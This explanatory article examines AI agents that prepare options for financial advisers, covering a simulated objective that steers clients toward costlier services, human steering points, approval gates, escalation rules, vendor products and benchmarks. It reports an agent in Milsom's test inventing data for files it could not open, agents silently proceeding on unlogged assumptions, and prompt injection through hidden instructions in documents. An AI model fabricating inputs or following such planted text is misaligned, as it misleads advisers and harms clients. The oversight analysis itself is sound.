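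The reference service can hide a similar loss. In one constructed case, a service is worth 1 to the client and 1/4 to the manager, while the reference service is worth 3/4 to the client and 1/2 to the manager. The first service is the client's best option, but the rule removes it before any weighing takes place because the manager would do worse than under the reference. The client loses a quarter of the available value, yet a report on the effect of the weight would show no loss. Kurz and colleagues therefore want firms to record both losses and compare the final choice with the best service the client could have had under the law and the mandate.

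### What the simulation found

Kurz and colleagues then built four imaginary mandates: a business sale, a retirement drawdown, a foreign-currency debt and a portfolio concentrated in a few holdings. Each had an original and a corrected version of the client's liabilities, which gave eight decision states. The software chose among three portfolios at three levels of service, plus a reference service that held cash.

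With complete specifications, it made the intended choice in all eight states. The researchers then left things out or changed them:

- When they set the client's liabilities to zero, two recommendations broke the client's liquidity requirement.
- When they removed the manager's terms and substituted free staff time and 100 hours of supervision, two recommendations needed more supervision than the firm could supply.
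- When they changed the client's weight to 0.35, four choices changed, though all four still satisfied every constraint.

The changed weight would probably be the hardest of these errors for a firm to catch. A compliance check for whether a recommendation is permissible would pass all four altered choices. To catch the changed weight, a reviewer would have to know the intended weight or see the option that wasn't chosen.

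Even with the intended weights, the software chose a more expensive service than the one that was best for the client in six of the eight states. The portfolio was the same in each comparison, and only the level of service differed.

| Mandate | Weight on the client | Chosen service | Client's best service | Client's loss (EUR) | Manager's gain (EUR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sale | 0.95 | Standard | Standard | 0 | 0 |
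| Retirement drawdown | 0.90 | Advisory | Standard | 1,190 | 3,062 |
| Foreign-currency debt | 0.85 | Specialist | Standard | 2,264 | 10,381 |
| Concentrated holdings | 0.98 | Advisory | Standard | 1,178 | 6,656 |

The six states give only three distinct results, because the original and corrected versions of each mandate produced identical differences. The client's loss is the fall in her overall score, converted to euros, rather than the extra fee alone. That score includes a cash value that Kurz and colleagues chose for better service, so a client who cared less about the extra service would lose more than the table shows.

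In the concentrated-holdings mandate, the choice moved to a more expensive service even at a weight of 0.98, which almost entirely favors the client, because the manager stood to gain so much more than the client lost. Kurz and colleagues propose a screen that would require a firm to revise its policy in such a case unless it could document an additional client benefit at least as large as the loss, but they didn't apply it in this simulation.

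They also ran the chosen services through the exchange rates and bond yields of 2022, with constructed returns for growth assets. Compared with the cash reference service, clients ended with €77,967 less on average, and managers earned €8,816 more. Five-year government yields rose from about −0.48% to 2.45%, much more than the 1.5 points in the worst scenario, and cash did comparatively well, so the result doesn't show that the managers' interests caused the loss. The manager's income had no market component and would have been the same in any year. The comparison does illustrate that the formula trades off a fairly certain gain for the manager against an uncertain one for the client.

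In a separate test, AI models received the same specification in three styles of instruction. With each style, they reached all 32 prescribed decisions, which were 28 recommendations and 4 justified refusals to proceed. Calculators supplied the outcome of every option and software blocked unsupported proposals, so this tested whether the models could follow a specification. They didn't have to think of options or notice that the firm had left one out.

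All the mandates, preferences and service terms were constructed, and no real advisers took part, so the euro figures illustrate how such an objective can behave rather than estimate what clients lose in practice. Outsiders can't easily check the work because access to the research records is restricted. The paper appeared in the journal of the Swissi Institute for AI, where Kurz and two of his six co-authors work. The general mechanism seems sound to the extent that it follows from the arithmetic, but the size of its effect in a real firm is unknown.

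### How ranking can move the choice

The order of the list doesn't matter to the client who wants to be close to 50%, because she compares every option with her own target. It matters more to someone who can't make that comparison. An adviser who hasn't examined the plans, like the uninformed boss, has good reason to take the top one, and which plan that is depends partly on the ranking formula.

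Kurz and colleagues gave each of their three portfolios for the entrepreneur a score for return and a score for liquidity. This example shows how sensitive a ranking can be.

| Way of combining the scores | A (return 9, liquidity 2) | B (return 6, liquidity 6) | C (return 3, liquidity 9) | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 18 | 36 | 27 | B |
| Add them | 11 | 12 | 12 | B and C tie |
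| Multiply, counting liquidity twice | 36 | 216 | 243 | C |

The client and the portfolios are the same in every row. Liquidity could be counted twice by accident, for example if one part of the software scored "access to cash" and another scored "ability to meet bills". In 17 constructed comparisons between multiplying and adding, the two methods gave the same winner or winners in seven, partly overlapping winners in six and completely different ones in four. Kurz and colleagues chose these cases to explore the effect, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often it would happen with real clients.

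An agent can tell the adviser which measure it used, but "ranked by overall suitability" would hide how the options in this table differ. Showing her the separate scores would be more useful, because she could see that C has much better liquidity than B but half the return, and ask which the client cares about more.

### Asking for other options

An obvious objection is that the agent loses control of the list if the adviser can ask for something else, such as 50% when it offers 75%. Romer and Rosenthal trace the official's power to "barriers to entry" that keep rival proposals off the ballot. These barriers are much lower for an adviser with an AI agent, who can get another plan within minutes, than for voters, who can't easily write their own school budget.

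How well this works depends on what the adviser asks for. If she asks for "another option", the same agent with the same objective may well suggest 70%. If she asks for plans at 35%, 50% and 65%, she gets a fair spread without knowing the right answer beforehand. That is easy when only one number varies, but the client with two pensions and a flat has to make several choices. Five choices with four possibilities each would produce 1,024 plans. The adviser can't look at them all, so she needs some idea of which part of the plan to question.

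The adviser also needs time to judge the plans the agent returns. If a proper independent check takes three hours and she has 150 clients to review in a year, checking every plan takes 450 hours and checking one in five takes 90. The agent can write extra plans at almost no cost, but reading them adds to her work. If her firm adopted the agent so that she could take on more clients, she may no longer have the hours she needs to challenge its plans.

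A client knows what it is like to live with her current arrangements, but she may not know how a new portfolio works or whether the firm earns more from it. Lupia (1992) models referendum voters in a similar position, who know more about the status quo than about a new proposal and aren't sure what its author wants. In his model, a credible endorsement can help voters learn about a proposal they don't fully understand. An adviser's recommendation can serve as that endorsement, but the client learns little from it if the adviser has only repeated the agent's recommendation.

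A firm can make some of these demands in advance. It could require every shortlist to include the cheapest adequate service or the option with the highest client score, and to state what the client would give up by taking the agent's choice instead. In three of Kurz and colleagues' four mandates, this rule would have returned the standard service to the adviser's shortlist with a euro figure beside it, and she could have asked about the difference without redoing the analysis.

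Such a rule can't supply facts that the agent never had. If the entrepreneur hasn't mentioned that she owes €1.8 million, the agent may list B as her best portfolio even though B can't cover the payment. Ten more plans from the same records wouldn't reveal the debt, so the adviser would have to ask the client.

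## How does the work run, and where does the human steer it?

A *steer* is any human input that changes what the agent does or what someone finally chooses. It can be a goal, a limit, an answer, a correction or a decision. An adviser who asks a client about a debt missing from the client's records is steering the agent, even without changing its settings. A hypothetical case with simple numbers shows where each kind of steer enters the work.

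### A tax bill and three ways to pay it

A client has $2 million invested, 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. She owes $300,000 in tax and has no spare cash. Her adviser asks an AI agent how she could pay, and it drafts three options.

In Option A, she sells shares that cost her 40% of what they are worth now, so 60 cents of every dollar sold is a gain. At a flat 20% tax on gains, she pays 12 cents in tax and keeps 88. To end up with $300,000, she has to sell $300,000 ÷ 0.88 = $340,909 of shares.

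In option B, she borrows $300,000 for a year at 7%, which costs her $21,000 in interest, and she still has to repay the loan. In option C, she sells $300,000 of bonds. She has made no gain on them, so she owes no further tax.

| | A: sell shares | B: borrow | C: sell bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost within the year | $40,909 in tax | $21,000 in interest | None |
| Shares left | $859,091 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
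| Bonds left | $800,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 |
| Shares as part of the portfolio | 51.8% | 60% | 70.6% |
| Her wealth if shares fall 30% | $1,401,364 | $1,319,000 | $1,340,000 |
| Her wealth if shares rise 30% | $1,916,818 | $2,039,000 | $2,060,000 |

(The last two rows look one year ahead and subtract B's loan and interest. They leave out dividends, bond interest and tax on gains she hasn't yet realised.)

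The adviser can use arithmetic for part of the decision. Option B amounts to holding $300,000 of bonds with borrowed money, which makes money only if those bonds earn more than 7%. It also looks safer than it is, because shares are still 60% of the portfolio but 70.6% of what the client owns after subtracting the loan, the same as in C. She might want B anyway, perhaps because she expects a payment in a few months, or because she is about to buy a house and wants all $800,000 of bonds available.

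Choosing between A and C is harder. C costs nothing now, but it leaves more untaxed gains in her shares. If she sold all her remaining shares at today's prices, she would end up with $1,556,000 under either option. Choosing A therefore means paying a $40,909 bill early if a client plans to sell soon, but the $40,909 is closer to a real loss if she never plans to sell.

C is also riskier than A. If shares fall 30%, she loses $257,727 under A and $360,000 under C, and if they rise 30% she gains the same amounts. Whether the larger possible gain is worth the larger possible loss depends on how she would live with each result. An agent could calculate an answer from a number for her risk tolerance, but the choice would then depend on that number, which somebody has to get from her first.

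### From the request to the shortlist

The adviser first steers the work by setting the goal. "Pay the tax as cheaply as possible" leads to C, and an agent given only that instruction could rank C first without mentioning risk, even if it made no mistakes. The goal "Pay the tax and keep the portfolio about as risky as it is now" rules C out.

Next, the adviser sets limits. If she caps shares at 65%, the software removes C before she sees it. B stays if the software measures shares against the portfolio, but not if it measures them against the client's wealth after debt. An adviser who types "65%" may not realise that she also needs to choose between these measures.

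The agent may then need more information, such as whether the client plans to sell her shares in the next few years. It can ask or guess. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, warns that an unsure agent typically goes ahead silently, leaving no log of its assumption and no moment at which a person could have stepped in. In the tax case, an agent might assume that the client will hold her shares for decades, count the $40,909 as a pure loss and put A last, and the adviser would see the ranking without the assumption behind it.

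The adviser can also correct facts. Perhaps the record of what the client paid for her shares leaves out the dividends she reinvested, and the true cost is 70% of their value. The client would then need to sell only $319,149, and the tax would be $19,149, which is less than the interest on the loan. An adviser who knows the client's history could spot the error in a minute if the draft shows the 40%, but probably won't if it shows only the final amount.

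### From the shortlist to the trade

None of the three options keeps the client at 60% in shares without a loan, so the adviser asks for one that does. The agent works out option D, which is to sell $193,966 of shares and $129,310 of bonds. This covers the bill and $23,276 in tax, and leaves the client at exactly 60% in shares. At 65%, the tax would be $12,364. The adviser now knows how much tax each limit would mean, which the original list didn't show. By asking for another option, she also takes back some of the agent's power over the shortlist.

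Choosing a plan and authorising the trades are separate decisions. Suppose the client prefers A because she wants fewer shares anyway. On Monday the adviser authorises the sale of enough shares to raise $340,909 at that day's price, but the price falls 5% before the trade. The same shares now bring in $323,864, or $286,364 after tax, leaving the client $13,636 short. Plan A was still the right choice, but the authorisation relied on an outdated price. Authorisations would be safer if they expired after a set time or once the price had moved by more than a set amount.

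Finally, someone can stop the work. Stopping before the trade wastes little more than the research. After the trade, the client can buy the shares back, but she generally still owes tax on the gain. Stopping partway through can be worse than either, for example if the bonds are sold but the tax payment never goes out. Anyone who can stop an agent therefore needs to know which steps it has finished.

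### Steering early or approving at the end

A firm could skip most of this steering and have the adviser approve only the finished plan. She would have less to do, but the agent would already have settled every open question in the plan she was judging. *Designing for Doubt* describes how uncertainty at one step carries into later ones. If the agent guesses wrongly about the client's plans on the first day, it compares the wrong costs on the second and writes a persuasive case for the wrong option on the third. Because the agent only prepares options, its errors can be reversed until someone acts on them. The adviser can correct the guess on the first day by answering one question, but by the third day she has to notice it first.

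Early steers have their own weakness, because people give them before they have seen any figures. A client may say at the start that she would never go above 60% in shares, and change her mind on learning that this costs $23,276 in tax now. A firm could deal with this by having the agent include the best option that breaks one of the client's own limits, clearly marked. (It shouldn't do so with legal limits.)

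*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a formula for the timing. It models a junior AI agent that can hand a task to a more reliable senior, and at each step it compares handing over now with finishing alone. The junior should hand over when its estimated chance of success falls below

q − γ/L + (remaining steps × κ)/L

where q is the senior's chance of success, L the loss from a mistake, γ the cost of handing over and κ the cost of each further step. If an adviser takes the senior's place and is right 95% of the time, a mistake costs $10,000, her time costs $300 and each step costs $10, the threshold is 92% at the end of the task and 94% with 20 steps left.

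Under the formula, asking early is only slightly better than asking late, because an agent's steps use few resources. The better reason to ask early is that one answer can change every step after it. The formula doesn't capture this because it assumes that the senior takes over the whole task, whereas an adviser usually answers one question and lets the agent carry on.

Asking too often also takes up the adviser's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software development, treats human attention as a third budget alongside money and risk. It proposes choosing the way of working with the highest expected value after subtracting weighted penalties for computing, failures and people's time. If an agent asks an adviser six questions a year about each of her 150 clients, and each takes five minutes to answer, she spends 75 hours a year answering them. Each organisation sets the weights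 as a matter of policy, and a firm that gives its advisers' time a high weight will get an agent that asks fewer questions and makes more assumptions.

### Permissions, hard limits and approval gates

A person's instructions are only useful if the agent follows them, and a firm can't rely on the language model alone to follow them. The firm also needs controls in the software around the model.

The simplest control is a permission for each tool. In the tax case, the agent has to read the client's holdings and what she paid for them, and write a draft into the planning software. It doesn't need to delete anything or place a trade. Anthropic describes such permissions on its support page for connectors, which link its Claude models to other software. The settings group each connector's tools into types such as read-only and write/delete. An owner of a company account marks the tools "Always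 allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users can't override these settings.

Claude also inherits each user's access rights in the connected system, and the settings can only narrow them. A custom connector with a shared login, however, can reach everything that login can. If a firm connected its client database through an administrator's account, a trainee's request might draw on every client's file.

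A blocked tool is a *hard limit*, meaning a restriction that ordinary software enforces and the agent can't override, whatever it concludes. An instruction never to trade isn't a hard limit, because the model could misread it or follow hidden instructions in a document it opens (an attack known as prompt injection). But hard limits only work for rules that a program can check, such as a 65% cap on shares once someone has defined how to measure it. Software can't check whether a client would lie awake worrying about a plan.

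"Needs approval" creates an *approval gate*, a point where the agent must stop until a named person authorises the next step. How much a gate helps depends partly on what it shows. A message that only asks whether the agent may update a client's record encourages quick approval. If the message shows that the cost of the client's shares will change from 40% to 70% of their value, and which document the new figure comes from, the adviser can check the change, though they may not.

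Many agents also keep a memory for each client so that the adviser doesn't have to repeat information. Its entries can keep influencing the agent's work long after anyone intended. If the client remarked in a bad year that she wanted no more than 60% in shares, and the agent saved this as a fixed preference, it may leave C out of every later shortlist. The adviser may not know that the saved preference exists. A date and a source on each entry would help, as would an approval gate before the agent turns a remark into a rule. The ability to save to memory counts as a write permission, even if the agent can't move the client's money.

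A change log records who changed what, and when. It lets the adviser see that the cost figure was 40% on Monday and 70% on Tuesday, and rerun the options with either. Firms may also want logs as evidence in a dispute. The agent's assumptions are often the most useful entries for steering, but a plain list of tool calls omits them. It would show that the agent opened the client's file and ran a tax calculation, but not that it assumed she would keep her shares.

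### When should the agent stop and ask?

A firm can require human approval at the steps it foresees. For other steps, the agent needs a rule about when to call a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a technical guide to building agents, proposes that the agent stop and call a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a budget.

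*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, has a similar rule. The agent contacts a person when its confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, when the action has irreversible side effects such as a transfer of funds, or when it is stuck in a loop or has reached its step limit. The message must state the reason, what has happened so far and what the person needs to do. For the tax case, it might read: "I can't tell whether the client plans to sell her shares before 2030. The order of A and C depends on it. Please ask her."

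Ordinary software can enforce the conditions on irreversible actions and budgets. In *A2H*, a predefined list marks the irreversible actions, so a transfer needs approval however sure the agent is. Software cannot enforce the condition on success in the same way, because that condition depends on the agent's estimate of its own success.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) works out what a bad estimate costs. In its model, asking a person costs a fixed amount of labour, and acting wrongly costs more. The agent minimises the expected cost by asking whenever its chance of being right is below

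1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If the adviser's review costs $300 and an error costs $10,000, the agent should ask the adviser whenever it is less than 97% sure. If an error costs only $1,000, the threshold falls to 70%. The paper also proves that systematic bias in the agent's estimates, in either direction, raises the expected cost.

When an error costs $10,000 and a review costs $300, an agent that is right 90% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 98% never requests a review, and its errors cost an average of $1,000 per case. An agent that is right 99% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 95% always requests a review, spending $300 to avoid an average loss of $100. Overconfidence costs more in this example, and it is harder to notice because it doesn't annoy users with unnecessary reviews.

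The model leaves out some of what makes advice difficult. It treats the human's answer as correct by definition, so a review never misses an error. It also requires a clear definition of a right answer. The agent with the wrong cost figure may be 99% sure of its calculation, and the calculation may be perfect, because the mistake is in the record. When the remaining question is whether the client prefers A or C, a high confidence estimate means only that the agent expects to guess her answer correctly. A preparing agent should leave that choice to a person however confident it is, and use the escalation rule only for questions that come up while it prepares the options.

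A firm can test the estimate before relying on it. *Act or Escalate?* runs models on cases of varying difficulty and treats the accuracy at which they ask for help half the time as the threshold they use in practice. If an agent stops asking once it is right about 80% of the time, but the firm's costs justify this only at 97%, the agent asks too little. Some checks need no estimate. For example, a program can compare the recorded cost of the shares with the client's old statements and stop the agent if the two disagree.

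### "Agents prompt people" at Arca

Arca, a US wealth manager that calls itself "AI-native", built its service around agents that start much of the work. Aman Singh, its lead AI engineer, described the design in Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People*, an October 2026 interview. The agents do most of the background work, but they are limited to analysis and proposals. A human adviser handles trades and every other movement of money.

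A task can take up to ten days. Singh described the work as stop-start, with many people, decisions and handoffs. In a case like the tax bill, the agent might spend minutes on the options, then wait three days for a statement and another four for the client to answer a question. Arca therefore keeps a memory for every client, which records what has happened, what comes next and who is responsible for each action. The agents also add to this memory.

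"All of our safety restrictions are fully deterministic," Singh said, meaning that fixed rules, rather than the agent, determine when they apply. The agent can use some tools by itself, but none that involve risk to the client. Arca also restricts the code its agents write to analyse client data. Its software translates the code into a strict format and discards the original, presumably because a request in a known format is much easier to check than an arbitrary program. All this is the company's own account, and only an outside test could show how well the limits work.

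Singh summed up the approach as "agents prompt people more than people prompt agents". This could serve clients well, because an adviser with 150 clients may not remember in March that one of them faces a large tax bill in April, while an agent can check every file each night. Joe McQuaid of the advisory firm Concurrent similarly told Greenberg that the firms that win will have workflows that "surface the right action to the right person" before anyone looks for it.

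Such a system also chooses what doesn't reach a person. Arca's restrictions stop an agent from moving money without a human, but not from failing to mention something. If the agent misses the tax bill, no adviser is asked to decide anything, and the client pays a penalty. Protocols like *A2H* add to this risk because they aim to minimize contact with people to avoid overloading them. An adviser who works through a queue of prompts all day may also stop looking for problems outside it.

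A firm can reduce this risk by setting some triggers itself instead of leaving them all to the agent. Conor Curtis of the software company Practifi told Greenberg that before automating a process, a firm must define what triggers it, who is responsible for it, what counts as finished and which actions need approval. For example, the firm could schedule a review of every client's tax position in February, regardless of the agent's assessment of each file.

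The firm can also check a random sample of the clients the agent didn't flag. Suppose there are 110 of these clients and the agent missed a problem with 5 of them. A careful review of 22 chosen at random would have about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. The firm wouldn't find every problem this way, but it would probably learn that the agent misses some.

### Claude for Financial Advisors

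Arca built its own *harness*, the software that connects a model to tools, memory and rules, but most advisory firms will buy one. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Advisors on 14 September 2026, according to *Anthropic targets financial advisers with new Claude tool* in The Straits Times. It connects Claude to software and data from companies such as BlackRock, Charles Schwab and Addepar. Its tasks include reviewing whether a portfolio needs rebalancing and combining a client's holdings and recent activity into one brief, according to *Everything we know so far about Anthropic’s ‘Claude for financial advisers’* in Spear’s.

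In the tax case, Claude could read the client's holdings and draft the three options, and the adviser would then decide what to do. The product asks for explicit permission before it acts and keeps detailed logs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Targets Financial Advisors With New Claude Tool*. Executives at Anthropic and BlackRock say that it doesn't give direct investment advice. That limit fits an agent that prepares options without choosing among them, though an adviser may find a rebalancing review hard to tell apart from advice.

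How closely a firm's setup matches this idea depends partly on its settings. Anthropic's general connector settings let an owner mark a tool "Always allow", even if the tool writes data. A firm that relies on permission requests should check what each connector is allowed to do without one. The company-wide restrictions come only with Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. Cohen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Enterprise plan urged for advisors in Claude roll-out* that smaller advisory firms may struggle to pay for Enterprise, which has the stronger data controls. These firms are also the least likely to have someone on staff to supervise an agent.

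Anthropic's earlier *Agents for financial services* offers financial firms ten agent templates for work such as preparing meetings and checking valuations. Each agent can run in two ways, which give people different chances to steer it. It can run as a plugin alongside an analyst, who can correct it as it works. It can also run as a managed agent on Anthropic's platform, for hours or on a nightly schedule, with permissions for each tool and a log in which compliance staff can inspect every tool call and decision.

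Anthropic says that in both cases users review and approve the work before it goes to a client or anyone acts on it. But an agent that runs overnight has nobody to answer its questions, so it must either stop and wait or guess and finish. A firm that wants the tax options ready by morning may prefer the guess. It could have the agent finish the draft and list every guess at the top.

Arca uses Claude as its main model, so much the same model can work under either Arca's controls or Anthropic's. Singh says Arca's engineers decide what the agent can access, and the company's advisers work within those rules. Anthropic supplies controls to many firms, and each firm decides how tightly to set them. Anthropic's approach suits more kinds of business, but it gives firms more opportunity to set the controls carelessly.

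### Schwab's advice on permissions

Schwab is a *custodian*, a company that holds clients' assets on behalf of independent advisers. Salinger (2026) reported in *Claude has entered the chat. Will tens of thousands of RIAs reply?* that Schwab was the only custody partner at the launch of Claude for Financial Advisors. Through the connection to Schwab, Claude can access client balances, positions, transactions and money-movement data, according to Asianet Newsable.

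Lisa Salvi of Schwab told Burton that marketing content is a safer place to start using agents, and she would mostly keep them away from client data at first. Her advice is cautious, given that Schwab supplies such data to an AI product. The two are consistent if the data connection is meant for firms that have already learned to manage an agent's permissions, but a firm that signed up in the launch week may not have.

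Following her advice strictly would also postpone the work that makes an agent useful for preparing options. Without client data, an agent can explain that people pay tax bills by selling shares, borrowing or selling bonds, but it can't work out that this client would have to sell $340,909 of shares, or that option C would take the client to 70.6%.

Using Salvi's distinction between reading, writing and deleting data, a firm could begin by giving the agent read access to the holdings of a few clients who agree to it, and blocking every tool that writes or deletes. The adviser would copy anything worth keeping into the client's record herself. This is slower, but a wrong cost figure would stay in the draft unless she copied it too. Curtis thinks firms should expand an agent's autonomy as it proves reliable. Comparing a few months of drafts with the adviser's final recommendations would give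 the firm some evidence of how reliable the agent is.

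## How good is the work these agents prepare?

A firm can learn how reliable an agent is by comparing its drafts with the advisers' final recommendations, but this takes months. Published tests are a quicker, rougher guide. The best models now match or beat professionals most of the time on office tasks with complete instructions, but they have done worse on multi-step financial analysis. The best-known tests also cover only parts of preparing advice for a client.

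### Office tasks with complete instructions

The broadest test is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, which sells some of the models tested. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including personal financial adviser. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work. In the main comparison, which used 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked a professional's work against a model's without being told which was which.

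Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the 2025 paper, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, published on 23 April 2026, reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies have since released stronger models, including the one OpenAI describes in *GPT‑6 Astra*, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

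A more recent ranking leaves out the human professionals. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version of GDPval in which a panel of judges compares models' work on 220 tasks in pairs. The company converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. It ranked Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, first with 1866 points, against a fixed 1600 for the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Under the usual Elo formula, a 266-point lead means winning about 82% of the time. A wealth management firm can use this ranking to choose between models, but not to judge how close a model's work comes to an adviser's.

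GDPval's headline score is also an average over very different jobs. Each occupation has only 5 of the 220 tasks, so a score for financial advisers alone would depend on those five. Two expert graders who compared the same work agreed 71% of the time.

The severity of failures matters more to a client than their number. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the work by GPT-5, a 2025 model, that had lost in comparisons. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers dangerously wrong advice. GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 2% of all its work was catastrophic. If that rate held in financial advice, an adviser who received one plan a year for each of 150 clients could get up to three catastrophic plans a year. A firm would learn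 more from the equivalent figure for the newest models than from another one-point rise in the win rate.

In the same study, much of the benefit depends on review. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. If she tries the model once and does the work herself when she isn't satisfied, GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would make her slower than working alone. GPT-5, at 39%, would make her 1.12 times as fast, and a model that satisfied her 85% of the time would make her about 2.3 times as fast. These estimates assume that she always recognises bad work, and they leave out catastrophic mistakes.

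GDPval also gives the model everything it needs to know at the start. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Clients rarely give a complete brief, so an adviser who passes on a client's request unchanged may get weaker work than the adviser would expect from the headline score.

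### Questions for a financial analyst

The evaluation company Vals AI tests a narrower skill, the work of an entry-level financial analyst. The first version of its Finance Agent test had 537 expert-written questions on matters such as recent company filings, according to Milsom, who wrote a wealth management benchmark. Agents could search the web and the US regulator's database of filings. The best model in the first results, OpenAI's o3, got 48.3% right at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, The Decoder reported. By 4 May 2026, the top score in *Finance Agent v1.1* was 64.37%, from Claude Opus 4.7.

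Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* is a harder test with 927 expert-reviewed questions. In Vals AI's summary of results, no model scored above 58% with partial credit, and every model scored below 46% when only perfect answers counted. Models could handle simple retrieval but were unreliable on longer tasks that needed precise numbers and knowledge of industry conventions. In the hardest categories, which included financial modelling, the best score was 23%. Newer models may have since scored higher.

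The scores measure accuracy against set answers, so they don't show whether a human analyst would have done better. The stricter score is probably more useful for advice, because a client can't rely on a retirement plan with the wrong tax on the flat, even if the fund charges are right and the plan deserves partial credit in a test.

Scores also depend heavily on who writes the test. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 60.0% on FinanceAgent and 88.5% on OpenAI's internal set of investment-banking modelling tasks. The internal score is far above the 23% that Vals AI found for its hardest categories. The two sets may differ in difficulty and scoring, but outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's to check.

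### Assistant work in a wealth management office

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, tests tasks closer to those of a preparing agent. Milsom built a simulated office with a client database, a document store, a project tracker and a chat system where language models played the colleagues. The agent had 12 tasks, such as adding up a client's assets, calculating capital gains, projecting a pension and preparing a year-end tax summary. Programs tested the results against 49 checkpoints, such as whether a file had the right columns and whether its figures matched a fresh calculation. Milsom did not compare the agent with human assistants.

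Milsom gave the agent each task twice, once as a short request and once with details such as where to find the files and how to lay out the answer.

| | Short request | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 (49%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Average number of steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost per task | $0.14 | $0.12 |

The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is several generations old, and most of its failures had little to do with finance. It ran into login pages, requested files from addresses that didn't exist and failed to send messages. Models have since become much better at operating software. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using real computer environments. The completion rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how a current agent would perform.

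The effect of the detailed request may last longer, since it matches what GDPval found when instructions got shorter. On the asset total, the agent went from passing 20% of checkpoints to 100%, but three tasks that ended in messages or coordination with colleagues didn't improve. An adviser can therefore improve some work just by writing a more detailed request, but other work depends on how well the firm has connected the agent to its systems.

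More worryingly, when the agent couldn't open a file in the pension and asset tasks with the short request, it made up data and carried on. A program with a fixed set of steps would normally have stopped with an error message, and the adviser would have known that something was missing.

### Tests of advice itself

Reading company filings and adding up assets are only part of preparing advice. Kurz and colleagues mention two newer benchmarks that test work closer to the recommendation. FiduciaryBench (2026), from WealthSchema, consists of US planning and conduct tasks linked to their sources. The AI Advice Evidence Benchmark, which a vendor wrote, covers the investor's circumstances, the mandate, suitability and human approval. Unlike arithmetic tests, these benchmarks could show whether an agent collected the evidence a recommendation needs.

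A vendor that writes its own test can choose tasks its product handles well and may publish only the flattering results. Model ML, which sells agent software to financial firms, worked with OpenAI to test a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 on Model ML's own benchmark of 20 client workflows. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol used 39% fewer tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) than Claude Fable 5 to make presentations, and that finance professionals found the slides needed far less rework. This may help a firm that makes many presentations, but neither result measures whether the plan on the slides suits the client.

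To test suitability directly, researchers could give the same client files to agents and human advisers, then have independent advisers judge the recommendations without knowing who wrote them. Some files should lack a fact that the recommendation depends on, so that the right response is to ask for it. Otherwise, an agent that always recommends something could score as well as one that checks whether it has enough information.

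### Six kinds of error

An overall score also hides which errors an agent makes, and some are much easier to find in a finished plan than others.

| Error | Documented example | What a reader needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing client fact | Kurz and colleagues left out debts, and two simulated portfolios then held too little cash | Knowledge of the client from outside the plan |
| Wrong calculation | GPT-4o misapplied tax bands in Milsom's test | The inputs and the steps |
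| Outdated tax or product rule | No rate from the tests above | The rule and the date the agent took it from |
| Unsupported claim | GPT-4o made up data for files it couldn't open in Milsom's test | The source document |
| Skewed choice of products | No rate from the tests above | The products the agent left out, or many plans side by side |
| Hidden instruction | No rate from the tests above | The original document, including text that doesn't show on screen |

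*Wrong calculations* are the easiest errors to find. Suppose income up to $50,000 is taxed at 20% and anything above that at 40%. Someone who earns $60,000 owes $10,000 on the first $50,000 and $4,000 on the rest, or $14,000 in total. If the agent fails to cap the lower band, it applies 20% to the full $60,000 and another 40% to the last $10,000, and gets $16,000. A reader who has the income and the tax bands can find the mistake in a minute, and a conventional tax calculator can catch it too.

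An *outdated rule* can make the answer wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. The client with the $300,000 tax bill would sell $340,909 of shares at a 20% tax on gains. If the rate had risen to 24% after the model's training ended, she would receive only $291,818 after tax and be $8,182 short. Repeating the calculation with the old rate wouldn't reveal the error, but a reader would catch it if the plan stated the rate and the tax year beside the result. It would be safer still for the agent to take rates from a table the firm keeps current, rather than from memory.

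An *unsupported claim*, such as an invented pension value, can look just like a supported one, and the projection based on it may be otherwise flawless. Patwardhan and colleagues found that all the leading models they examined sometimes invented data or miscalculated. A reader can find an invented figure only by checking the source, so linking each figure to its document helps more than a confident explanation.

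A *skewed choice of products* can arise even if nobody puts the firm's interests into the agent's objective. Large fund companies probably appear far more often than small ones in the text a model learns from, so the model may suggest their funds more readily. Each plan could be defensible by itself, but if five funds were equally good, each should come first in about 20 plans out of 100, and a fund that came first in 60 would need explaining. The firm can also replace the funds' names with neutral labels and run the cases again. If the ranking changes while the charges, risks and holdings stay the same, the names were influencing it.

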